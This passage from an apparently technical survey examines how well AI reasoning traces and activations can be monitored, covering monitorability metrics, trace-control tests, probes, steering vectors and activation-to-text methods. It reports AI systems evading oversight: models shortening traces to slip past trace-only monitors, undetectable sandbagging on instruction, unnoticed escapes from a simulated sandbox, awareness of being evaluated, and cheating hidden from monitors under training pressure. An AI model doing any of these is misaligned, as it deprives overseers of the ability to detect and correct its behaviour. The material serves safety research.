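This is less reassuring the more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that can differ between models. The objection would be much weaker if models could carry out a dangerous plan with as little written reasoning as Claude needed to copy an option.

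### Measuring monitorability

A person monitoring a model may need only to predict one property of its behaviour, such as whether it is about to cheat, rather than fully explain its reasoning. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can make such predictions from the available evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) includes the model's actions, outputs and any other available evidence in its definition, as well as the trace.

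OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* introduces three kinds of test to measure the monitorability of traces. Intervention tests generalize the hint test. Researchers make a controlled change to the input, and a monitor has to detect its effect on the reasoning. Process tests use problems with known solutions, and the monitor checks whether the model took a valid route to the answer. In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts a property of the output, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests. For the Countdown puzzle, we could add a hint that the solution starts with 5 × 7, check whether the model combined the numbers the way its trace describes, or predict whether its final equation uses a number twice.

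The monitor is itself a language model, and *Monitoring Monitorability* scores its verdicts with a measure called g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. If a monitor flags 80% of the runs with cheating and clears 90% of the honest ones, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0, and one that flags nothing scores 0 because its true positive rate is 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if only 5% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

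A monitor can have a high g-mean² even if most of its alarms are false. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones has a g-mean² of 0.81. If one run in a thousand involves cheating, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case it catches.

The score also depends on the monitor and the property being monitored. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, as the monitor in its main comparisons, and a weaker monitor might miss more. Almost any reader could predict the loan model's recommendation from its traces. But a monitor that reads one trace at a time would almost never find a sign that nationality decided the recommendation, so the score for that property would be close to zero.

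OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading traces can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code in April 2026, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They also added a filter that makes intervention tests less sensitive to questions where chance variation is much larger than the intervention's effect.

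### How far models can control their traces

Another risk for monitoring is that a model may shape its trace for the reader. To test whether models could do this, OpenAI gave them harmless instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or ending every sentence with a given word. The test set contains over 13,000 tasks, each combining one such instruction with a problem from an existing benchmark. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the share of traces that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 reasoning models.

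The models understood the instructions, and often wrote in the trace that they were breaking them but continued anyway. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised compliance only slightly. Larger open models complied somewhat more than small ones, but compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics in a 7-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo family.

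Length has some effect simply because a longer trace gives the model more chances to slip. A model that follows the instruction in 99% of its sentences will complete a 20-sentence trace without a slip about 82% of the time, but a 200-sentence trace only about 13% of the time. If the OLMo model's traces grew longer during training, that could account for part of its decline too.

OpenAI concluded that models' control over their traces was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but cautioned that nobody knew why that control was so low or whether it would stay low. Following an instruction about letter case is also only a proxy for whether a model with a bad aim of its own could keep that aim out of its trace. OpenAI began reporting the measure for each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

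### The drop with GPT-6 Astra

The reassuring result did not hold for GPT-6 Astra. According to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, the model followed the instructions in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The figure was 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Because the traces are of similar length, trace length cannot explain much of the difference.

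Astra's traces also became less revealing without such instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes Astra as less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its trace, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. This is partly because Astra writes less for the same task, which gives a monitor less to read.

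OpenAI compared monitors given only the trace, only the actions, or both. Astra sometimes evaded the trace-only monitor. It shortened its traces more when it knew about the monitoring and was doing something undesirable. According to Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, monitors given both still worked reliably, and the company uses these in practice.

A model's actions are less help in detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, even monitors built to catch sandbagging did not detect it. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly. The experiment tested whether Astra could sandbag when instructed, and is not evidence that it does so without instruction.

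Another test was more encouraging. OpenAI asked Astra to solve an extra mathematics problem alongside its main task without alerting the monitor. Astra solved such problems, but a monitor that saw both its trace and its actions detected the extra work every time. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, and that evasion is largely limited to tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. However, the monitor was looking specifically for unrelated mathematics, which made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use.

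### How much Astra can do without writing

If evasion is limited to what a model can do without a trace, it is important to measure that limit. AISI estimates it by giving models mathematics problems and requiring an answer with no written working. It measures a problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need to solve it. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports AISI's December 2026 finding that Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes.

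The minutes measure the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model computes. The estimate may also be too high. In the system card, AISI warned that it had had little time for testing and that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, in which case the model could partly remember answers it seems to work out. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the September estimate at about 30 minutes, where its author would have expected 5 to 9 from Astra's general ability.

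Even if contamination accounts for much of the jump, the reply to Anthropic's hint test is now weaker, because it depended on a wide gap between copying a hint and doing anything difficult. A competition problem that takes a good student half an hour is much harder than copying a hint, though still far easier than a plan that an agent carries out over several hours.

### Monitors that see only actions

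AISI's December report covers models from several companies. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The results come from pre-release tests, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

AISI's findings on control over traces agree with OpenAI's. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when prompted to, but doing so over tens of thousands of words was still difficult for them. AISI has no figures on how often models do anything like this in ordinary use.

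If traces become less informative, monitors will have to rely more on actions, so AISI also tested a monitor that saw models' actions but not their reasoning. The models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, while earlier models stayed below 15%. A model codenamed DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not name, reached 32%.

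These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs and escaped unnoticed in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Monitorability scores are harder to interpret when models notice that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning trace that evaluators were reading the trace. Gemini's trace at least revealed something useful, but a score from a test that the model recognizes may not apply to ordinary use.

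凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind also acknowledged a decline in monitorability for Gemini 4 Argon. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Possible causes of the decline

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in general ability. It denies training directly on the content of the traces and denies that changes to the architecture were responsible, although Astra makes limited use of a design that passes activations through some layers repeatedly. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes OpenAI's explanation because the drop is much larger than earlier trends would predict.

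Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes more systematically. The study covers pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. Its two indirect measures are how much a model can do without a trace and how well it can control the trace it writes.

The main finding about pretraining concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

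$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives every actual token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. The study finds that models with lower perplexity reason better without a trace, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. A plausible reason is that much of the text in the training data gives results without the working behind them, so a network can predict it better if it learns to do some of that working in its activations.

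draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also collects evidence of a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and what their trained versions can do without writing. The post calls on every frontier lab to publish both numbers. The correlation alone cannot settle the cause, since models with lower perplexity usually differ in size and training data too. For monitoring, this may make little practical difference: developers lower perplexity because it makes models better, and they are unlikely to stop.

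The other finding is that reinforcement learning and model-written training data can increase a model's control over its trace. This seems to contradict the March results, in which control collapsed when the OLMo model trained on mathematics. Both can be true if the effect depends on the training tasks. A run that rewards only right answers to mathematics problems does not reward following instructions about style, while the training of a commercial model usually includes many tasks that reward following instructions. The instruction-following learned from those tasks might extend to the trace.

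OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. A model that could work without a trace may still write an informative one, and a model with good control over its trace may never use that control to mislead anyone. Even so, the company expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

### Training for monitorable traces

Reinforcement learning can also make traces more informative. Anthropic's models mentioned hints increasingly often early in training, and Yu and colleagues saw a model come to depend more on its trace when it trained on hard mathematics. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that RLVR can produce such gains without rewarding them. It treats monitorability as separate from ability and examines whether the gains extend beyond the training tasks. These gains are hard to rely on. In Anthropic's experiment, the rate at which models mentioned hints stopped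 rising at 28%, and there was hardly any gain in the loan experiment, where the model could apply the rule without reasoning about it.

The obvious way for developers to reward monitorability directly is to have a monitor read the traces during training and to penalise the model whenever the monitor finds something bad. This is dangerous because the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by writing less about its behaviour. *Do models say what they learn?* recounts a finding by Baker and colleagues that this pressure can produce models that still cheat but no longer mention it in their traces. OpenAI has committed to not putting such pressure on the traces of its frontier models.

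A safer reward would favour traces that are informative, whatever they reveal. Information theory offers a candidate in mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. For a prompt $X$, a trace $T$ and an output $Y$, it is

$$I(T;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, T)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If a model answers a question with A half the time and B half the time, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. A trace that always makes clear which answer is coming removes all of it and scores 1 bit, and a trace that reads the same in both cases scores 0. The reward does not depend on whether the trace looks innocent, so it gives the model no direct reason to leave out something incriminating.

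The loan model shows where this would fall short. We can predict its recommendation from the applicant's nationality 99.5% of the time. If that accuracy also holds for sampled responses, the trace can remove at most about 0.05 bits of uncertainty, so the formula would barely reward the model for mentioning nationality. We could leave the prompt out of the formula and measure only how much information the trace gives about the recommendation. The loan traces would then already score well, because each one contains reasons for the recommendation that follows, so this version wouldn't encourage the model to mention nationality either.

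A reward for accurate traces would have to compare each trace with the true cause of the model's decision. Researchers know that cause in a hint test or the loan experiment because they planted it, but they don't know it for a strategy that a model found by itself during training. OpenAI is looking for training methods that encourage informative traces without teaching models to hide things, and for monitors that read the activations instead of the text.

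## Finding reasoning operations in the activations

A monitor that reads activations gets a list of thousands of numbers for every layer and every token, and none of them has a label. To interpret these lists, researchers mainly use probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that reads a chosen property from the activations, such as whether the model is about to backtrack. Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders appeared earlier, in the attempt to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. (Methods that describe activations in free text are the subject of the next section.)

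### Reading backtracking with a probe

To build a probe for backtracking, researchers collect many traces and record the activations of one layer at the end of each sentence. They label a sentence 1 if the model backtracks next and 0 if it carries on. A linear probe then estimates the probability of backtracking from the activations $h$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w \cdot h$ multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Suppose there were just two activations, with weights 1.5 and −0.5 and an offset of −1. Activations of 2 and 1 would give 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 82%. Activations of 0.5 and 1 would give −0.75, a probability of about 32%.

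Researchers test the probe on problems left out of its training. They often score it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random sentence that comes before a backtrack above a random one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Researchers keep the probe simple because a large classifier might compute the prediction itself instead of reading off what the model has already computed.

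### Answers that appear in the activations first

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would finally choose. Linear probes on a single position did little better than chance, probably because no single token reliably holds the answer throughout a long trace. The researchers succeeded with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier position, then combines the activations and classifies the result.

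At each point in a trace, they compared the probe with two other methods. One forced the model to answer immediately, and the other had a second language model judge from the text whether the first had settled on an answer. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the text monitor matched their accuracy only later. In a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's final answer over 90% probability before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

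On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference in how quickly the probe's and the text monitor's accuracy rise. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text tracked its activations less closely than R1's did, even on hard questions.

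The probes also give some evidence on whether backtracking is only for show. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in R1's final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. R1 backtracked in about 1 of every 1,000 steps in these traces and about 3 of every 1,000 in the others. When the researchers also counted reconsiderations and sudden realizations, the figures were 20 and 45 per 1,000. R1 changes course more often when the probe shows uncertainty, although harder questions could cause both.

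It is less clear whether the probe's reading changes before the text does. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered twice as often shortly after a jump in the reading, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for gpt-oss-120b the text tended to change first. The pattern also depended on how long a window the researchers allowed between the two events. The probe can therefore identify traces where backtracking is likely, but not what triggers a particular backtrack.

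Other probes predict whether an answer is correct. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that this information is easy to read from the activations, yet the models often keep checking answers that are already right. This illustrates a general objection to probes, that they can find information the model does not use. Forced answering partly answers this objection for the early answers on MMLU, because the model can give the answer when interrupted. To show that the model uses the information in its normal reasoning, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

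A probe may also pick up something simpler than it seems to. Answers are more often wrong when they are long, written with low confidence, or given to hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares a correctness probe with these simpler signals. Once question difficulty is included, activations from early in the reasoning add little to predicting correctness across questions. They still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty cannot explain the difference.

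Length causes a similar problem for backtracking. *The Value Axis* (2026) studies a direction for whether the model is on the right track, and compares 1,584 competition-mathematics traces that contain backtracking with 2,966 that do not. About 83% of the traces with backtracking reach the range of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, but only 45% of those without it do. The comparison in that range therefore includes most of the backtracking traces but only the longest of the others. Comparing traces of similar length on the same question would reduce this problem.

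### Steering backtracking up and down

The usual way to compute a steering vector is to subtract one average from another. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, write it as

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{j \in D_-} h_j$$

where $D_+$ contains examples with backtracking and $D_-$ is the comparison set. If two activations average 2.0 and 1.0 with backtracking and 0.5 and 1.2 without it, then $v$ is (1.5, −0.2). While the model writes, the researchers replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. A positive α should produce more backtracking and a negative one less.

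They studied three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in 500 traces. To get a vector for backtracking, they averaged the activations over each backtracking passage and the token just before it, then subtracted the average over all the traces. They estimated in which layer the vector would most affect the next token, leaving out early layers where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced it. Vectors for expressing uncertainty worked the same way.

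The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe's weights can be used as a steering vector, so steering can test whether the direction a probe reads has any effect. However, a vector that steers backtracking may not reliably predict it, as is the case with the base-model vector from Ward and colleagues.

Steering might make a model write "wait" only because a large change to the activations disturbs the network in general. To test this, Ward and colleagues compared their backtracking vector with random noise, the average activation, simply scaling up the activations, and vectors for deduction and problem setup. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these. But random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common, so an experiment without a noise control could mistake a general disturbance for a backtracking mechanism. The best vectors came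 from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence, which suggests that they capture something that leads up to backtracking.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether low confidence leads to backtracking. The researchers studied three 32-billion-parameter models. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, but about 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer. After each proposal, the researchers inserted the beginning of a sentence in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations at low ratings from those at high ratings.

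This confidence direction also controlled backtracking. In Qwen 3 32B, subtracting it after a proposal raised the probability of a next word like "wait" or "but" by 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22. A "commitment" direction, computed from the difference between final and earlier proposals, worked about as well on this measure but hardly affected the model's stated confidence. The ratings under positive and negative steering differed by 1.2 points with the commitment direction and 4.3 with the confidence direction.

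The two directions were also nearly perpendicular. The confidence direction favoured words such as "flawless" and "questionable" in one of the models. The commitment direction favoured connectives such as "however" and, in the same model, the start of the tag that ends the reasoning. Two quite different directions can therefore have the same effect on backtracking, so we cannot tell from a successful steering experiment what the direction represents.

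Steering continuously from a proposal in the middle of a trace shortened the rest of the trace by an average of 1,323 tokens, and steering with the opposite sign lengthened it by 2,511. Neither reduced accuracy much. Steering towards confidence from the start shortened traces by 8–20%, but Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy.

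It is less clear whether the models normally use this direction. Without steering, its strength correlated with the decision to stop in Olmo and Qwen (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64), but not in the distilled model. In some traces, the model stops searching and gives a low-confidence answer, so confidence cannot be the only thing that ends the reasoning.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses two controls that would help test a backtracking vector. One shrinks the vector to the size of the change that occurs naturally between two inputs. The other replaces the model's activations with real ones from a run that shows the desired behaviour. A backtracking vector probably works through a side effect if it works only at several times its natural size, or if it has effects that real activations from a backtracking trace do not have.

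*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of such a side effect. A model predicts numbers that follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 or 700, and the experimenters steer its activations in a straight line from one mean towards the other. When the mean of the predictions reaches 500, they spread out much more than they should, because the activations have left their normal range. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering along a curved path instead, through activations the model normally produces.

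Average effects can also hide failures. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs, even though the average effect was positive. Steering worked better when the activation differences between examples with and without the behaviour pointed in similar directions. Hu and colleagues add that steering too strongly can make a reasoning model return to its original behaviour. Researchers should therefore report results for individual inputs and for several steering strengths.

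### The geometry of reasoning operations

The same subtraction can also help to read the activations. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, looked for eight operations in the traces of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. They included recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts, deduction and arithmetic. GPT-5 divided correct traces into passages and labelled each one with an operation $c$. The direction for that operation is

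$$d_c = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_{\neg c}}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{\neg c} \rVert}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average representation of its passages and $\mu_{\neg c}$ that of all others. The denominator scales the direction to length 1. The researchers scored each new passage by how far its representation lay along $d_c$. The operations separated best in the middle layers of all three models.

Passages of arithmetic contain many digits, and final answers come at the end, so a classifier might do well without detecting any operation. Jeong and colleagues therefore trained other classifiers on just the position of a passage or the words in it. The average AUROC over the eight operations was:

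| Information available | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position in the trace | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words in the passage | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

In Qwen3-8B, the activations still distinguished the operations with an AUROC of 0.919 on passages containing words typical of a different operation. This also worked well among passages from similar positions. The same word had different activations depending on the operation around it. These differences were small in early layers, grew towards the middle and shrank near the end.

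The activations also depend on the preceding text. When the first token of a new passage could not attend to the 30 tokens before it, its score for the correct operation fell. A step's correctness affects the activations less. In traces with wrong final answers, the AUROC was 0.955 for passages containing a factual error and 0.971 for similar passages without one, so these directions mostly capture what kind of step the model is writing.

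However, GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text of the trace, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages. The word classifiers only counted words, and a better classifier would predict the labels more accurately from the same text. The controls therefore rule out simple cues from wording and position, but the model may only be representing the reasoning operation its text expresses, as it must to continue that text sensibly. The study did not steer the model with these directions, and it left out backtracking, which can extend over several passages.

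### Features that respond to "wait"

Probes and steering vectors need a researcher to choose a behaviour in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of features from a large sample of activations. In a common version, an encoder computes the feature strengths $f$ and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

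$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features. With a larger λ, each activation list has to be rebuilt from fewer features. Researchers can then look for a feature that is strong in backtracking passages and weak elsewhere, and name it after the behaviour.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a name may be wrong. Suppose that backtracking adds two equally large parts to the activations. One part comes from the word "wait" and contributes 3 along a single direction. The other depends on what the model is reconsidering and contributes 1 along each of nine other directions, for a total length of √9 = 3. If each direction has its own feature, the best strength for each feature is its direction's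 contribution minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, the feature for "wait" keeps a strength of 2 and the other nine drop to zero, so the autoencoder loses everything about backtracking except the word. The paper proves more generally that the expected size of what survives of the part that varies shrinks exponentially as that part spreads over more directions.

They then tested features in six models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning traces from ordinary web text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate it into web text that contained no reasoning. This noticeably activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination.

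For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples. It wrote text that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature barely activated. None of the 248 features passed this test. Some responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to phrases such as "We are given". Strengthening each of three top features in Gemma-3-12B lowered its accuracy on GPQA, from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%.

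The test is strict, since the search for counterexamples could run for up to ten rounds and a single feature is unlikely to respond to every form of reasoning. The count of word-driven features also includes some with weak effects, and most of the models were not reasoning models. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that several features together could represent backtracking. A feature that responds to "wait" may also have a real function, because the model's output becomes part of its input and the word can affect what it does next. But before calling it a backtracking feature, researchers should check that it still activates when the text is paraphrased without "wait", and that it doesn't activate when "wait" appears in an unrelated context such as a bus timetable.

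Some models reason in their activations without writing any words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a backtrack when one answer leads for at least three steps, another then leads for at least three, and the model ends on the second. The model backtracked in 32% of cases and was more accurate when it did. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question, compared with 25% by chance. A model can therefore backtrack without writing a word like "wait", but these results don't show that models that write out their reasoning use the same mechanism.

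### Tracing components through a whole trace

All of these methods start from text or from a behaviour that someone has labelled. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) starts from the reward instead. Its method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), searches for the neurons or autoencoder features that help the model reach a right answer over the whole trace.

Attribution methods usually explain a single next token. In the Countdown trace, applying them to the "35" after "5 × 7 =" will identify the components that multiply. But the model may have solved the puzzle because other components made it go back and "keep the 3 for last" a few words earlier. Once those words are in the text, the components that produced them may have little further effect on "35". Resampling experiments found the same difference between plans and calculations.

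IPG adds up the effects of a component over all tokens and weights them by the outcome. With the zero baseline that Li and colleagues used, the score of component $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IPG}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, h_{t,i} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}} \log \pi(x_t \mid s_t;\, \gamma h_t)\, d\gamma\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the token the model wrote at step $t$, $s_t$ is the text before it, and π is the probability the model gave that token. The derivative measures how much a small increase in the component would favour the token. The integral averages this effect while all activations in the layer grow from zero to their real values, because the effect at a single point can be misleading. $A_t$ is the GRPO advantage of the whole trace. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed.

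The earlier group has two right traces, weighted +1.73 each, and six wrong ones, weighted −0.58 each. If a component adds 0.4 to the log-probability of the written tokens in each right trace and nothing in the wrong ones, its weighted total is 2 × 0.4 × 1.73 ≈ 1.4. If it adds 0.4 in all eight traces, the total is about zero. A component that produces "wait" equally often in right and wrong traces would therefore not stand out.

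Li and colleagues tested the scores by switching off the highest-ranked features in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, compared with 59.8% when they switched off random features. On a test of general instructions, the score fell only from 12.1 to 10.8, so switching them off mostly hurt mathematics. Strengthening the top neurons had smaller effects. Accuracy rose to 65.8% on the competition problems and from 24.8% to 33.3% on GPQA-Diamond, where strengthening random neurons gave 26.8%.

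They also switched groups of neurons off directly to build a reference set of the ones that mattered. The top neurons from IPG overlapped with this set by 30.5%, compared with less than 10% for older attribution methods and about 6% for random choice. IPG is thus a much better substitute for this direct test than the older methods, but it still misses most of the reference set.

A high score shows that a component matters for the outcome, but not what it does. The researchers therefore looked at the passages where each selected feature was most active. One feature responded to calculations such as "0.25 * 80 = 20", another to "first step" and a third to "Therefore". The features also tended to be active at different stages of a solution. But naming features from such passages raises the same doubt as naming one after "wait", so these names need the same paraphrase tests.

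### An inventory without a rule

These tools can list operations, with directions or components for each, and give some idea of where in the network and when in the trace they are active. An internal strategy also needs a rule for choosing the next operation. For example, after a failed check, the rule would determine whether the Countdown model tries another combination or goes back.

One simple approach is to put probabilities on the arrows of the transition graph described earlier. *PRISM* (2026) sorts steps into four categories and estimates the probability of each one from those before it. With one preceding step, the estimate is

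$$p(c_t = j \mid c_{t-1} = i) = \frac{\text{number of times } j \text{ follows } i}{\text{number of times any step follows } i}$$

In the labelled Countdown trace, one check is followed by a new computation and another by a backtrack, so the formula gives each a 50% probability after a check. We can use more of the previous steps, but four categories over five steps already give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories. Even if the labels predicted the next step well, we would not know what information in the activations the model uses to choose it.

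*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) looks for the rule in the activations. It treats a trace as a series of hidden states. Each state, which might correspond to exploring or checking, lasts for some time and governs how the activations change from sentence to sentence. This is closer to a rule than a table of labels is, but a full explanation would also need to specify what makes the model switch between states.

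One candidate rule for the Countdown model is that it goes back when one attempt was too low and the next too high, as with 22 and 56 when the target is 38. If this rule is right, the model will keep computing after two attempts that are too low, but changing the activations at the second attempt from those that represent "too low" to those that represent "too high" will make it go back. A probe could locate those activations and steering could change them, but a researcher would still have to come up with the rule.

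## Translating hidden states into words

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should look for, and they have to name a sparse autoencoder's features after training it. Three newer methods turn activations into text without a prepared list of labels. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, natural language autoencoders describe them in a few short paragraphs, and the J-lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. The results are much easier to read than a list of feature strengths, but fluent text can still be wrong.

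### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models to accept activations as input. The prompt for such an oracle contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. For the Countdown model, we might ask "Has the model found a solution yet?" At each placeholder, the researchers add a recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$:

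$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The formula rescales $v$ to the same length as $h$. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 200, it divides $v$ by 20.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions a model had received, and others required a yes-or-no answer about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. For the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded positions.

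An oracle could do well on such examples by reconstructing the text the model was reading and answering from that, which researchers call text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also tested the oracles on information that was not in the text. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt contained only a name. Oracles for the open models got about 14% of the facts right, and untrained models about 5%. The models that had learned the facts answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly.

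The oracles thus extract information beyond what is in the surrounding text, but they miss most of what the model encodes. They also tend to guess when they have little evidence, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

The question can also influence the oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained similar oracles and found that simple rewording shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. Asking whether a model thinks it is being tested suggests an answer that the oracle can elaborate on.

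### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in words without being given a question. In the notation of *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA samples a description $z$ of an activation $h$ from $\text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$, while an oracle samples its answer to a question $q$ from $\text{AO}(\cdot \mid h, q)$.

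An NLA consists of two models adapted from the one under study. The verbalizer (AV) receives an activation in place of a word and describes it. The reconstructor (AR) sees only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbalizer with GRPO, rewarding descriptions more when they allowed a better reconstruction.

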